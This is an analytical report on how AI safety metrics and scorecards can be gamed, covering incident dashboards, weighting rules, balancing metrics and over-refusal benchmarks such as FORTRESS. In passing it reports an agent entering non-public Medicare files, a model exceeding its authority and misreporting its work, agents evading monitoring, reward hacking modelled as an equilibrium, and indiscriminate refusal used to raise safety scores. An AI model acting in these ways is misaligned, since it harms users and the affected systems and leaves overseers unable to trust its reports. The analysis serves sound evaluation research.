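The proactive rate remains in use elsewhere. TikTok's head of policy told the same royal commission that in the first quarter of 2026 the company had removed 98% of content in Australia before any user reported it. The inquiry had also heard of high volumes of antisemitism on TikTok, which is compatible with a high proactive rate, as the first row of the table shows.

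### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

Until 2026, companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, the times when a car stopped driving itself and a person took over. The California DMV, which licenses the tests, says the old rule covered any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. Journalists regularly ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

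A company could greatly change how often it reports drivers taking over, without changing its cars, by testing them on different roads. Suppose its drivers take over once every 1,000 miles in a busy city and once every 10,000 miles on motorways. If the company tests for 100,000 miles a year, it would record about 100 takeovers by testing only in the city and about 10 by testing only on motorways.

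| What the company does | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Drives half its miles in the city and reports every takeover | 55 | 1,818 |
| Drives a tenth of its miles in the city and reports every takeover | 19 | 5,263 |
| Drives half its miles in the city and reports only the 11 takeovers it considers relevant to safety | 11 | 9,091 |

The second company looks almost three times as safe as the first because it chose easier roads, and the third looks five times as safe because it chose a narrower definition. Publishing separate figures for each type of road would correct for the easier roads. The narrower definition is harder to correct for, because outsiders would have to examine the takeovers the company left out.

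Ranking companies by disengagements could also have made testing more dangerous, because a company could improve its figure by asking its drivers to be less cautious. Each time a driver takes over early as a precaution, the count goes up. Waiting to see whether the car recovers often avoids a disengagement, but the driver may wait too long.

Two of the largest testers, Waymo and Cruise, argued publicly in 2020 that the measure was a poor guide to safety. Both ranked near the top that year, so a poor ranking doesn't explain their criticism.

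In its reasons for the new rules, the California DMV eventually agreed that disengagement reports did not provide meaningful insight into safety, and complained of "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". It adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and some provisions take effect later than others. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists what manufacturers must now report: system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. The duties depend on the type of permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver.

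A takeover by a test driver now counts only if it responds to a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This removes the penalty for most precautionary takeovers but leaves more to the company's judgement. If a driver grabs the wheel because the car is passing too close to a cyclist, and the software was working as its engineers had designed it, the company might decide that no failure occurred. Hard braking and immobilised cars require less judgement, since sensors can record both. A company could reduce hard braking by making its cars brake too gently, but its collision figures would probably get worse.

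The new rules also add records that the companies do not write themselves. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that police in San Bruno stopped a driverless car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket, because state law did not provide for ticketing a car without a driver. A count of traffic tickets would therefore have been zero for driverless cars, however they drove. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance instead, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech.

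### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it only in August, so a dashboard of known agent incidents published in July would not have included it. A customer would have been wrong to take the absence of an entry as evidence of safe behaviour.

With *N* for the number of incidents that happen and *d* for the share that the company detects:

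expected number of recorded incidents = *N* × *d*

A recorded count can be low because few incidents happen or because the company detects few of them. It can also rise while safety improves. Suppose 20 incidents happen in the spring and the company detects a quarter of them, so the dashboard shows 5. The company then makes its agents safer and installs better monitoring. In the autumn, 15 incidents happen and the company detects 80% of them, so the dashboard shows 12. The recorded count has more than doubled, although actual incidents fell by a quarter.

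The amount of hate speech Facebook found doubled in one quarter of 2020. Rosen attributed the increase largely to better automated detection, which is plausible given how fast the software was improving. But a company whose hate speech problem had actually doubled would have an incentive to give the same explanation, so outsiders need separate evidence that detection improved before they accept it.

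Comparisons between companies have the same problem. A buyer who sees 12 incidents at one developer and 5 at another may choose the second, though its lower count may only reflect weaker monitoring. If enough buyers do this, developers lose customers by looking for incidents, and the easiest way to improve the record is to look less. The gap between June and August shows that an agent could enter a government system without its developer noticing for weeks, but it is not evidence that OpenAI looked less.

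A record of no incidents is weak evidence of safety when the detection rate is low. If a company detects each incident independently with probability *d*, the chance that it records none of *n* incidents is (1 − *d*)*ⁿ*. With five incidents, a dashboard would show zero 59% of the time at a detection rate of 10%, but only about once in 100,000 times at a rate of 90%. A zero is therefore much stronger evidence at the higher rate, and readers can't judge its strength unless the dashboard also reports the detection rate.

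Companies can estimate the detection rate, *d*, by staging harmless incidents without telling the monitoring team and counting how many it catches, although staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones. They can also compare two methods of detection. Suppose a review of logs finds 30 incidents, reports from outsiders reveal 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The log review caught 10 of the 20 incidents that outsiders reported, so its detection rate is about 50% and the true total is about 60. This assumes that the methods work independently. If both tend to find the most conspicuous incidents, the lists will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low.

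A third option is to copy Facebook's prevalence measure by checking a random sample of agent sessions, whether or not the monitoring software flagged them. This works for common problems, such as the severe evasion of monitoring that Zhang found in about 2% of coding sessions, but not for rare ones. If an agent breaks into an outside system once in a million sessions, a sample of 10,000 will contain no such case 99% of the time.

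The recording rule also matters more for agents than for posts, because it is less clear what counts as one incident. The developer could log the Medicare episode as a single intrusion or log each file the agent opened. It also has to choose which date to use. If it files incidents by month of discovery, the episode raises the August count and never appears in June's. If it files them by month of occurrence, someone has to revise the June count upward later, and readers who saw the earlier version may never notice.

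Insurers face the same delay because customers often report losses long after they occur. Insurers correct for this using past delays. If 60% of incidents usually come to light within two months, a count of 6 after two months suggests a final figure of about 10. A developer could publish this estimate next to the raw count once it has enough history to know its usual delays. The estimate would still leave out incidents that nobody ever discovers.

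## How weights, averages and minimum requirements shape gaming

How a publisher combines indicators into a single grade affects where a developer can gain with the least effort. The main issue is compensation, where a high value on one indicator offsets a low value on another. Averages allow compensation, while minimum rules and gates prevent it. A minimum rule sets the grade by the worst indicator, and a gate requires a model to reach a set level on one indicator regardless of the others.

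### Ten units of effort under three rules

Let *x*₁ to *xₙ* be the scores on *n* indicators, *w*₁ to *wₙ* their weights, which add up to 1, and *t*₁ to *tₙ* the required levels. The three rules are:

weighted mean = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

minimum = the smallest of *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*

gates: pass only if *x*₁ ≥ *t*₁, *x*₂ ≥ *t*₂, … and *xₙ* ≥ *tₙ*

Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to spend on two indicators with equal weight. Raising the first indicator by one point takes one unit, and raising the second by one point takes five. Spending all ten units on the first indicator raises it by 10 points and the mean by 5. Spending them on the second raises it by 2 points and the mean by 1. A developer who cares only about the mean will ignore the second indicator until the first stops rising.

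The other rules lead to different choices. In this table, both indicators start at 50.

| Rule | Best use of ten units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | All on the first indicator | Score rises from 50 to 55 |
| Minimum | Raise both together, at six units per point | Score rises from 50 to 51.7 |
| Gates at 51 | One point on each; the other four units gain nothing | Pass |
| Gates at 60 | None, since passing would cost 60 units | Fail |

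The minimum rule makes the developer work on both indicators, but it doesn't stop gaming. If the developer can fake a point on the second indicator for half a unit, ten units raise the minimum by 6.7 points instead of 1.7, but the hazard that indicator is meant to measure stays the same.

A publisher could also keep the mean and change the weights. With weights of 1/6 and 5/6, ten units raise the mean by 1.7 points wherever the developer uses them. But publishers rarely know how many units a point takes, and the number differs between companies. The weights would also reflect difficulty, while most readers expect them to reflect importance. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that weights in an average are trade-offs that set how much gain on one indicator makes up for a loss on another. Equal weights are also a choice, and the handbook notes that they can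 hide the lack of a basis for choosing others.

Some rules lie between the mean and the minimum. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) arranges them in one family, in which high scores make up less and less for low ones. For scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary mean is 50, the geometric mean 30, the harmonic mean 18 and the minimum 10. A geometric mean does give a greater incentive to work on low scores, as the OECD handbook argues, but the incentive may be too weak. In the example above, the developer would still gain more from the first indicator until its score was five times the second's. If the second is at 50, the first would have to reach 250 on a 100-point scale.

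### The multitask model

Economists studied the same problem in contracts for workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

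In its simplest form, the model works as follows:

1. A worker divides effort between two tasks. The employer can measure the results of the first but not of the second.
2. The worker's cost depends only on total effort, so an extra hour costs the same on either task. Workers will do a certain amount without any bonus, and will follow the employer's wishes about how to divide it.
3. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results on the first task.
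4. The worker puts each hour where it earns most. The second task earns no bonus, so any positive bonus on the first draws all effort away from the second.
5. If the job is worthless without the second task, the best bonus is therefore zero, even if the employer can measure the first task well.

The result is less extreme when the tasks compete only partly for the worker's effort. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and let *d* be the effort that the unmeasured task loses for each unit added to the measured one. If the worker doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to:

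best bonus rate = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

Suppose both tasks are worth 1 per unit. If each extra unit on the first takes a quarter of a unit from the second, the best bonus rate is 0.75. If the second task is worth 3 per unit and loses half a unit, the best rate is −0.5, so the employer should penalise measured results. If work on one task makes the other easier, a higher bonus is justified. A noisy measure also makes pay unpredictable, which adds a cost when workers dislike risk.

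In AI safety, the measured task might be refusing blunt requests and the unmeasured one protecting a model's weights from theft. The publisher of a scorecard has less control over the reward than the employer does, because customers and regulators decide how much a good score is worth. The publisher cannot set the bonus to zero, but it can decline to publish a ranking when the score omits something essential. The value of *d* for AI developers is unknown, and it could even be negative if a scorecard persuades a company to hire safety staff who also work on hazards that nobody scores.

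Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to the AI system itself. They assume that the system has a fixed budget of effort and acts as if it gave a weight *λ* to what evaluators reward and 1 − *λ* to what its developer wants. They prove that such a system will put too little effort into qualities that the evaluation doesn't cover. For example, if two qualities are equally valuable and each grows with the square root of effort, the ideal division is 50/50. If evaluators measure only one of them, the system puts 80% of its effort into that one when *λ* is one half, and 55% when *λ* is one tenth.

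Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug. That conclusion is too strong as practical advice, because their proof shows that some distortion remains but not that it is large. They don't estimate *λ* for any real system, and a developer that brought it close to zero would have solved most of the problem.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades recalculated

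The AI Safety Index averages six domains equally, so raising the grade in any domain by one full letter, such as from C to B, adds one point to that domain and 0.17 points to the overall score. The overall gain is the same for information sharing as for existential safety, the domain that covers plans and controls for extreme risks from future systems. Publishing more documents is probably much easier than producing a credible plan to control such systems, so a company that wants a better overall grade has a reason to publish documents first.

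The table uses the letter grades from the Future of Life Institute's results table, which differ slightly from those in the report's text. Every company's existential safety grade is its lowest or tied for its lowest, so that column also shows the result under a minimum rule.

| Company | Information sharing | Existential safety (lowest grade) | Mean of the six letter grades | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
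| Anthropic | B+ | D+ | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | B− | D+ | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | B− | D | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | F | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | F | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | D− | F | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The published scores are all higher than the means of the letter grades, apparently because the institute rounds down when it turns a score into a letter. Anthropic's 2.66 becomes a C+, although it is only 0.04 short of a B−. The rounding is enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

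With these grades, OpenAI could let existential safety fall from D+ to F and keep the same overall score by raising information sharing from B− to A, since each change is worth 1.3 points in its domain. Averaging by domain does limit this kind of trade-off. Information sharing has 10 of the 37 indicators and existential safety has 4, so an equal average of all the indicators would give them 27% and 11% of the total, instead of a sixth each.

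If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D and the other six would fail. This rule prevents a company from hiding its weakest domain, but it discards most of what the panel found. Meta would get the same grade as Mistral, despite better marks in every domain except existential safety. The 33 indicators outside that domain would not affect any company's current result, so the incentive to game would concentrate on the four within it, one of which tracks published safety research.

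Random grading errors also tend to lower a minimum, whereas they mostly cancel in an average. If a company is equally good in all six domains, and each grade has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, its lowest grade will be 0.38 points too low on average.

Applying gates first and then averaging would keep more of the information. With a gate at D+ in every domain, Anthropic and OpenAI would pass, and the average would put Anthropic first. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, recommends this order and proves that an average alone is not enough. Suppose system A scores 100 in five domains and 0 in the critical sixth, while system B scores 80 in all six. With equal weights, A wins 83 to 80. A similar example exists for any set of positive weights,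 because A loses only the critical domain's weight and B's uniform score can be set low enough to finish behind.

### A dimension on which most models score near 100

In the EuroSafeAI Alignment Index, saturation on one dimension can improve every model's grade. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) rates 17 models on matters such as human rights, support for democracy and historical accuracy. The page describes four equally weighted dimensions, but its preliminary table, dated the first quarter of 2026, gives three scores per model and uses their mean as the overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scores 74, 100 and 68, for an overall score of 81.

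Thirteen of the 17 models score between 93 and 100 on the second of these dimensions, so it can separate their overall scores by at most 2.3 points, compared with 8.7 for the first. But the second dimension also raises the average overall score from about 60 to 71, which has a large effect on the grades.

| | A (80 or more) | B (65–79) | C (50–64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all three scores | 1 model | 15 models | 1 model |
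| Mean without the second score | 0 | 2 models | 15 models |

EuroSafeAI could correct this by moving the grade boundaries, but it should not simply delete the dimension, because the other four models score 87, 87, 78 and 68 on it and readers would want to know about the last two. A minimum requirement of, say, 85 would flag those two without adding 29 to 33 points to every other model's score.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues this about evaluations of general AI and adds that putting two scores on the same 0–100 scale doesn't make a point on one worth as much as a point on the other.

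EuroSafeAI's newer dashboard lets readers choose the scoring rule. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models on reworded versions of 1,188 benchmark items and on simulated work scenarios built around them. The worst-case view counts only a model's lowest score on each item. Scores in this view were 14 to 37 points lower than in the average view, and the models' ranking could change.

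Even a model without special weaknesses would show some of that fall. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of five versions of a request safely, and the chances are independent, it answers all five safely only 59% of the time. The lower figure is more useful if an attacker can try all five. But Emmerson and colleagues then average the worst results across items, so a model can still make up for terrible answers about one hazard with good answers about another.

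Offering several views also lets a company quote the most flattering one. In a survey of 21 users, 17 agreed that they could tell which view the dashboard was showing, but only 10 agreed that they understood what the scores do not represent.

### Gates for permission to deploy

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes replacing averages with separate thresholds when regulators decide whether an AI system may operate in a setting such as a hospital. Assessors would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. Regulators would set a threshold for each dimension, depending on the country and the use, and a system that missed any threshold could not operate. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to clear the threshold. The proposal still allows weighted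 averages for low-risk administrative uses.

The proposal includes no data on how developers would respond, and its formula needs correcting. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but requires the risk score to be above a threshold, so higher scores must be meant to indicate lower risk.

Saparning claims that gates would mitigate metric gaming because excellent accuracy could not make up for poor control. Gates do prevent that compensation, and system A above would fail. But they also give developers an incentive to score just above the threshold and stop improving. Suppose the threshold is 70 and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 3 points. A system whose true level is 68 passes 25% of the time. If its developer can run the test four times and submit the best result, the chance rises to 69%.

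The confidence-interval rule is a good answer to this problem. With a 95% interval, the system would need a score of about 76, and its chance of passing in four attempts would fall below 2%. However, a system whose true level is 75, well above the threshold, would pass a single test only 38% of the time. A desirable side effect is that its developer would have a reason to pay for a longer and more precise test. But the interval covers only random error, so it doesn't protect against a developer who has trained the system on the style of the test.

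Gates also give companies a reason to lobby for lower thresholds. If the threshold is 70 and a system scores 68, the company can either raise the score by two points or persuade the regulator to accept 68. Saparning lists regulators' ability to tighten thresholds without the vendor's cooperation as an advantage, but regulators can loosen them just as easily. Companies would have a strong incentive to press for this, because under the proposal a company without a certificate could lose both its permission to operate and its insurance.

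Companies can weaken minimum requirements that they set for themselves, as their safety frameworks show. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the retreat from pledges to pause a "moving goalpost". They also found that few of the thresholds are quantitative, that Meta does not disclose its thresholds, and that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust requirements in response to what competitors do. xAI has no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. Companies would find it harder, though not impossible, to move a threshold set by a regulator.

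Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model suggests a minimum requirement that does not depend on a safety score. They observe that employers often restrict what workers may do when performance is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom than an official on a fixed wage, because the commission already directs the salesperson's attention to the job. A comparable rule for AI would bar companies from using a new model widely, even internally, until outside testers have finished their work. An inspector could check compliance from the dates, although the rule would do little good if the testing were superficial.

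### When improving one dimension worsens another

Work on one indicator can take effort away from another, and sometimes it directly makes the other worse. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 describes an experiment by Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), who trained image classifiers on four sets of facial data and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to prevent anyone from identifying individual records, improved privacy on all four sets. It also reduced fairness and explainability, and lowered accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. Training on more varied images had the fewest side effects, but no method improved all four properties.

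The drawbacks can also fall unevenly. In a study by Wasif and colleagues (2025), hospitals trained a shared model to detect Alzheimer's disease without exchanging patients' scans. Stronger privacy protection reduced accuracy by 14.8 points, and the hospitals with the least data were affected most. A single average across hospitals would not show this difference.

Stanford HAI concludes that improving one dimension tends to harm another, but it acknowledges that the studies cover specific tasks, not general-purpose systems. Its evidence on language models is weaker still. Cecchini and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models and found that GPT-4 ranked first on robustness and accuracy, while the much smaller Llama 2 7B ranked first on avoiding toxic output. This shows that the ranking depends on the dimension, but because different developers built the models in different ways, it does not show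 that making GPT-4 less toxic would make it less accurate.

Correlations between safety benchmarks have the same limitation, but they matter to anyone who averages benchmark scores. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.56 between models' abilities on AHB and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. If a publisher puts two such measures on the same scale and averages them, the spread of the averages is 47% of the spread on either measure, because models with opposite strengths and weaknesses end up with similar scores.

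When a scorecard averages its scores, a trade-off between two measures can remove any reason to fix a weakness. Suppose a system scores 60 on privacy and 90 on accuracy, and each extra point of privacy lowers accuracy by two points. Every improvement in privacy then lowers an equal-weight mean by half a point, so the developer leaves privacy at 60. If the scorecard instead requires at least 75 for privacy and 70 for accuracy, the system fails on privacy. Raising privacy to 75 would reduce accuracy to 60, so no version of the system passes. The developer has to find a better method, give up the deployment or persuade the regulator to lower a threshold.

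## Balancing metrics and the case of refusal and over-refusal

A trade-off between two measures can keep a developer from fixing a weakness, but a publisher can also use such a trade-off to discourage gaming. If the easiest way to game one indicator makes a second one worse, showing both reduces the reward for gaming the first. A second indicator chosen for this reason is called a balancing metric.

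### What makes a second indicator a balancing metric

A balancing metric must get worse when a developer games the original metric. Suppose a developer raises its model's score on a list of dangerous requests by making the model refuse almost everything. The model's score on a second list of dangerous requests would also rise, so adding that list would not discourage this tactic. The share of harmless requests that the model answers would fall, so that share is a balancing metric.

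Whether the trick still pays depends on how the publisher combines the two. With *w* for the weight on the first indicator in a weighted mean, gaming it gains nothing if:

*w* × gain on the first indicator ≤ (1 − *w*) × loss on the second

If refusing more often adds 10 points to a model's score for refusing harmful requests and takes 30 from its score for answering harmless ones, it raises the weighted average only when the first score has more than 75% of the weight.

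The idea comes from ordinary management. Andrew Grove, then president of the chipmaker Intel, recommended pairing indicators in his 1983 book *High Output Management*. A manager who watches only inventory levels may cut stock until the factory runs out of parts, so Grove paired inventory with shortages. Staff working to improve hospitals use "balancing measures" in the same way. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, advises a hospital that shortens patients' stays to check that readmissions have not risen. Both Grove and the institute were concerned mainly with the side effects of honest people concentrating on one number, rather than with cheating.

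| First indicator | Cheapest way to improve it | Balancing metric |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory in a factory | Stock too few parts | Shortages |
| Length of hospital stay | Send patients home too early | Readmissions |
| Dangerous requests refused | Refuse almost everything | Harmless requests answered |
| Test runs in which an agent cheats | Give up on difficult tasks | Tasks completed honestly |

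### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

A test of over-refusal needs harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. Almost any model will give a cake recipe, so these tests use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Stanford AIMS Lab describes it as pairing prompts that only sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. A typical harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, while a similar question about killing a person belongs in the harmful set. The test therefore catches both models that refuse because they see the word "kill" and models that answer everything.

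Even the number of items in each part acts as a weight. If a publisher averages all 450 XSTest items, a model that refuses everything scores 44% and a model that answers everything scores 56%. The average therefore slightly favours answering, whether or not the publisher intended this.

People wrote the XSTest prompts by hand, which limits their number. OR-Bench automates the work by having one language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound dangerous, while other models check the results. This produced about 80,000 harmless prompts, including a harder set of about 1,000. A separate list of 600 harmful prompts helps identify models that answer everything. Automation makes stale prompts easy to replace, but the checking models can be wrong. If they approve a rewritten prompt that is still dangerous, a model that sensibly refuses it loses a point.

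*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) points out that over-refusal tests are often separate from tests of resistance to attack, and usually cover subjects such as discrimination, violence and fraud. These tests give less coverage to fields such as chemistry, where the same knowledge can help people make a weapon or protect themselves from one. If a scorecard's harmful prompts are about nerve agents and its harmless prompts are about insults, a developer can make its model refuse all questions about toxic chemicals and lose very little on the harmless prompts.

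### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched an index that tests how models respond to harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. It uses the firm's versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and one of its own, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether models still refuse under common attack methods. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. Refusing harmful requests has the larger weight because of the severity of the harms.

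The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use.

| Risk area | Examples covered at launch | Examples left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive hacking | Malicious tool calls, extraction of safety policies |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety, chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Non-consensual sexual imagery |
| Data protection | None | Disclosure of personal or training data, model theft |
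| Human-AI interaction | None | Deception, manipulative design, flattery |
| Bias | None | Profiling, marginalisation |

Artificial Analysis's index leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement or depends heavily on context. This is a reasonable way to start, because if the answer key were disputed, every score would be too. But buyers may need the most help in those areas, and a developer that works only on the scored harms could raise its index score while its model becomes more deceptive.

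The choice of harms also fits poorly with the reason given for the index. Artificial Analysis introduces it by citing recent incidents in which models pursued their goals persistently and caused harmful side effects. A model that refuses every request for a weapon can still delete another team's files while carrying out a harmless task. The index would not have detected the problems that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which exceeded its authority and misreported its work.

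Companies that build models helped decide what the index measures. Industry partners identified the harms of most concern, and the taxonomy behind the index came from NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from other firms, including the model developers AI21, Reflection and Nous Research. Companies that build models know a lot about how people misuse them, but they also have an interest in which weaknesses get a public score.

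NVIDIA also offers tools for improving on the same list of risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), its new Model Risk Bench combines shared risk definitions, evaluations and "targeted post-training", further training to fix weaknesses found in the evaluations. This could make models much safer. It also makes it easier for developers to train towards the categories in the index, so later gains in scores will be weaker evidence of safety unless the models also improve on unfamiliar requests.

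The test conditions suit the refusal half of the score better than the over-refusal half. To simulate a motivated attacker, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters. An attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters off, but a hospital using the same model would probably keep them on, and they might block harmless questions about overdoses. The index would then overstate how helpful the model is to the hospital.

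### The score for refusing everything

A model that refuses every request scores 100 on the harmful half and 0 on the harmless half. If the index is a weighted arithmetic mean with weight *w* on the harmful half, the model's overall score is 100*w*.

| How the publisher combines the two halves | Refuses everything | Refuses half of all requests at random | Answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 50 | 50 | 50 |
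| Arithmetic mean, 2:1 in favour of refusal | 66.7 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Arithmetic mean, 3:1 in favour of refusal | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Harmonic or geometric mean, any of these weights | 0 | 50 | 0 |

None of these three models can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An arithmetic mean with equal weights gives them all the same score, but one that gives refusal more weight scores the model that refuses most the highest. The balancing metric therefore reduces the reward for indiscriminate refusal but doesn't remove it.

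A harmonic mean removes the reward for going to an extreme. HiveTrace uses one to rank guardrails, which are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Its score combines the share of safe content that a filter lets through with the share of harmful content that it catches, so a filter that blocks everything gets 0. But a harmonic mean can rate two very different failures as equally bad. A filter that catches all harmful content but passes only 10% of safe content scores 18 out of 100, the same as one that passes all safe content but catches only 10% of harmful content. A publisher who considers the second filter far more dangerous would have to give more weight to catching harmful content.

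### FORTRESS and the choice of weights

FORTRESS shows how much the weight matters for real models. Knight and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation company Scale AI, asked experienced testers to write 500 public prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. The prompts cover weapons, political violence and terrorism, and crime, and each has a harmless counterpart. For example, one harmful prompt asks for a modernised account of a 1950 Boston robbery in which the thieves systematically disable today's security systems, while its counterpart asks only for an account of the robbery.

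The two halves use different scales. For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains dangerous help. The risk score is the average share of questions to which a panel of AI judges answers "yes". The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Lower is better on both, so the table subtracts each score from 100 before averaging. The real models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are not a guide to current products.

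| Model | 100 − risk | 100 − over-refusal | Mean at 1:1 | Mean at 2:1 | Mean at 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 85.9 | 78.2 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 78.3 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 33.7 | 98.6 | 66.2 | 55.3 | 49.9 |
| Imaginary model that refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 75.0 |

If refusal counts twice as much as over-refusal, o1 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by half a point, but if it counts three times as much, Claude leads by a point and a half. Claude's risk score is 7.6 points lower and its over-refusal score is 16.6 points higher, so the lead changes at a weighting of 16.6/7.6, or about 2.2:1. Further testing of the two models could not show which weight is right, because that depends on how much unnecessary refusal a reader would accept to avoid some dangerous help.

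The last two rows are more worrying. At 2:1, the model that refuses everything beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 11 points, although nobody could use it for anything. Gemini's developer could also raise its score by making it refuse requests at random. Let *h* be the share of harmful requests a model refuses and *a* the share of harmless ones it answers. If it turns a small share *s* of its answers into refusals at random, its score changes by:

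*s* × [*w*(1 − *h*) − (1 − *w*)*a*]

At a 2:1 weighting, refusing requests at random raises a model's score whenever the model answers harmless requests less than twice as often as harmful ones. If we treat Gemini's risk score as the share of harmful requests it answers, it answers 98.6% of harmless requests and 66.3% of harmful ones, so random refusal would raise its score. It would not help o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose rates are much further apart. The balancing metric is therefore least effective for the models with the weakest safeguards. A publisher can check for this by adding a row to the table for an imaginary model that refuses everything and seeing which real models score below it.

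### What a 2:1 weight means in practice

A weight of 2:1 sounds as if it makes one harmful answer twice as bad as one unnecessary refusal. It would mean that only if harmful and harmless requests were equally common, as they are in FORTRESS. Let *π* be the share of harmful requests in actual use and *C* the number of unnecessary refusals that would be as bad as one harmful answer. To minimise total harm, the weights should be:

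weight on refusal : weight on answering = *Cπ* : (1 − *π*)

Suppose one request in 1,000 on these sensitive subjects is harmful. With a 2:1 weight, one harmful answer then counts as much as about 2,000 unnecessary refusals. If one request in ten is harmful, it counts as much as only 18. A figure of 2,000 may be too low for help with a biological weapon and too high for advice on a petty fraud, but a single weight applies to both.

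This is a reason to publish the two rates separately and let buyers choose their own weights. A laboratory that gives a model only to trained chemists expects few harmful requests and many sensitive ones, so it might prefer o1. The operator of an anonymous public chatbot might prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The calculation leaves out severity within each half and treats all harmless requests as equally valuable, even though refusing a nurse who asks about a dangerous dose could do serious harm.

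### Measuring both halves and ranking by one

Scale AI's *Fortress*, the public leaderboard for the test, shows both risk and over-refusal scores but ranks models by risk score alone, so a model that refused everything would come first. In the table of 26 models that gives both scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at the top although it refuses 21% of harmless prompts, more than any other model in the table. Newer models have reached risk scores as low as 8.24, compared with 12.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

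Ranking by risk means Scale AI doesn't have to choose a weight for over-refusal, and a careful reader can still find that score in the second column. But a company can advertise "first place" and leave the over-refusal score out. A balancing metric has little effect on the incentive to game if buyers and journalists look only at the rank.

Of the 26 models, 18 do worse than some other model on both scores, so they would rank below that model however the scores were weighted. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has a risk score of 30.4 and refuses 13.2% of harmless prompts, while o1 has a risk score of 19.4 and refuses 5.1%. A leaderboard's makers could mark these 18 models without deciding how to weigh risk against over-refusal, although they would have to allow for error where the scores are close.

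A publisher could also exclude models above a set risk score and rank the rest by over-refusal. With a limit of 20, four of the 26 models pass, and o1 ranks first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last. A model that refuses everything would also pass, but it would rank below all four. The publisher would still have to make a value judgement in setting the limit, since at 15 only Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pass.

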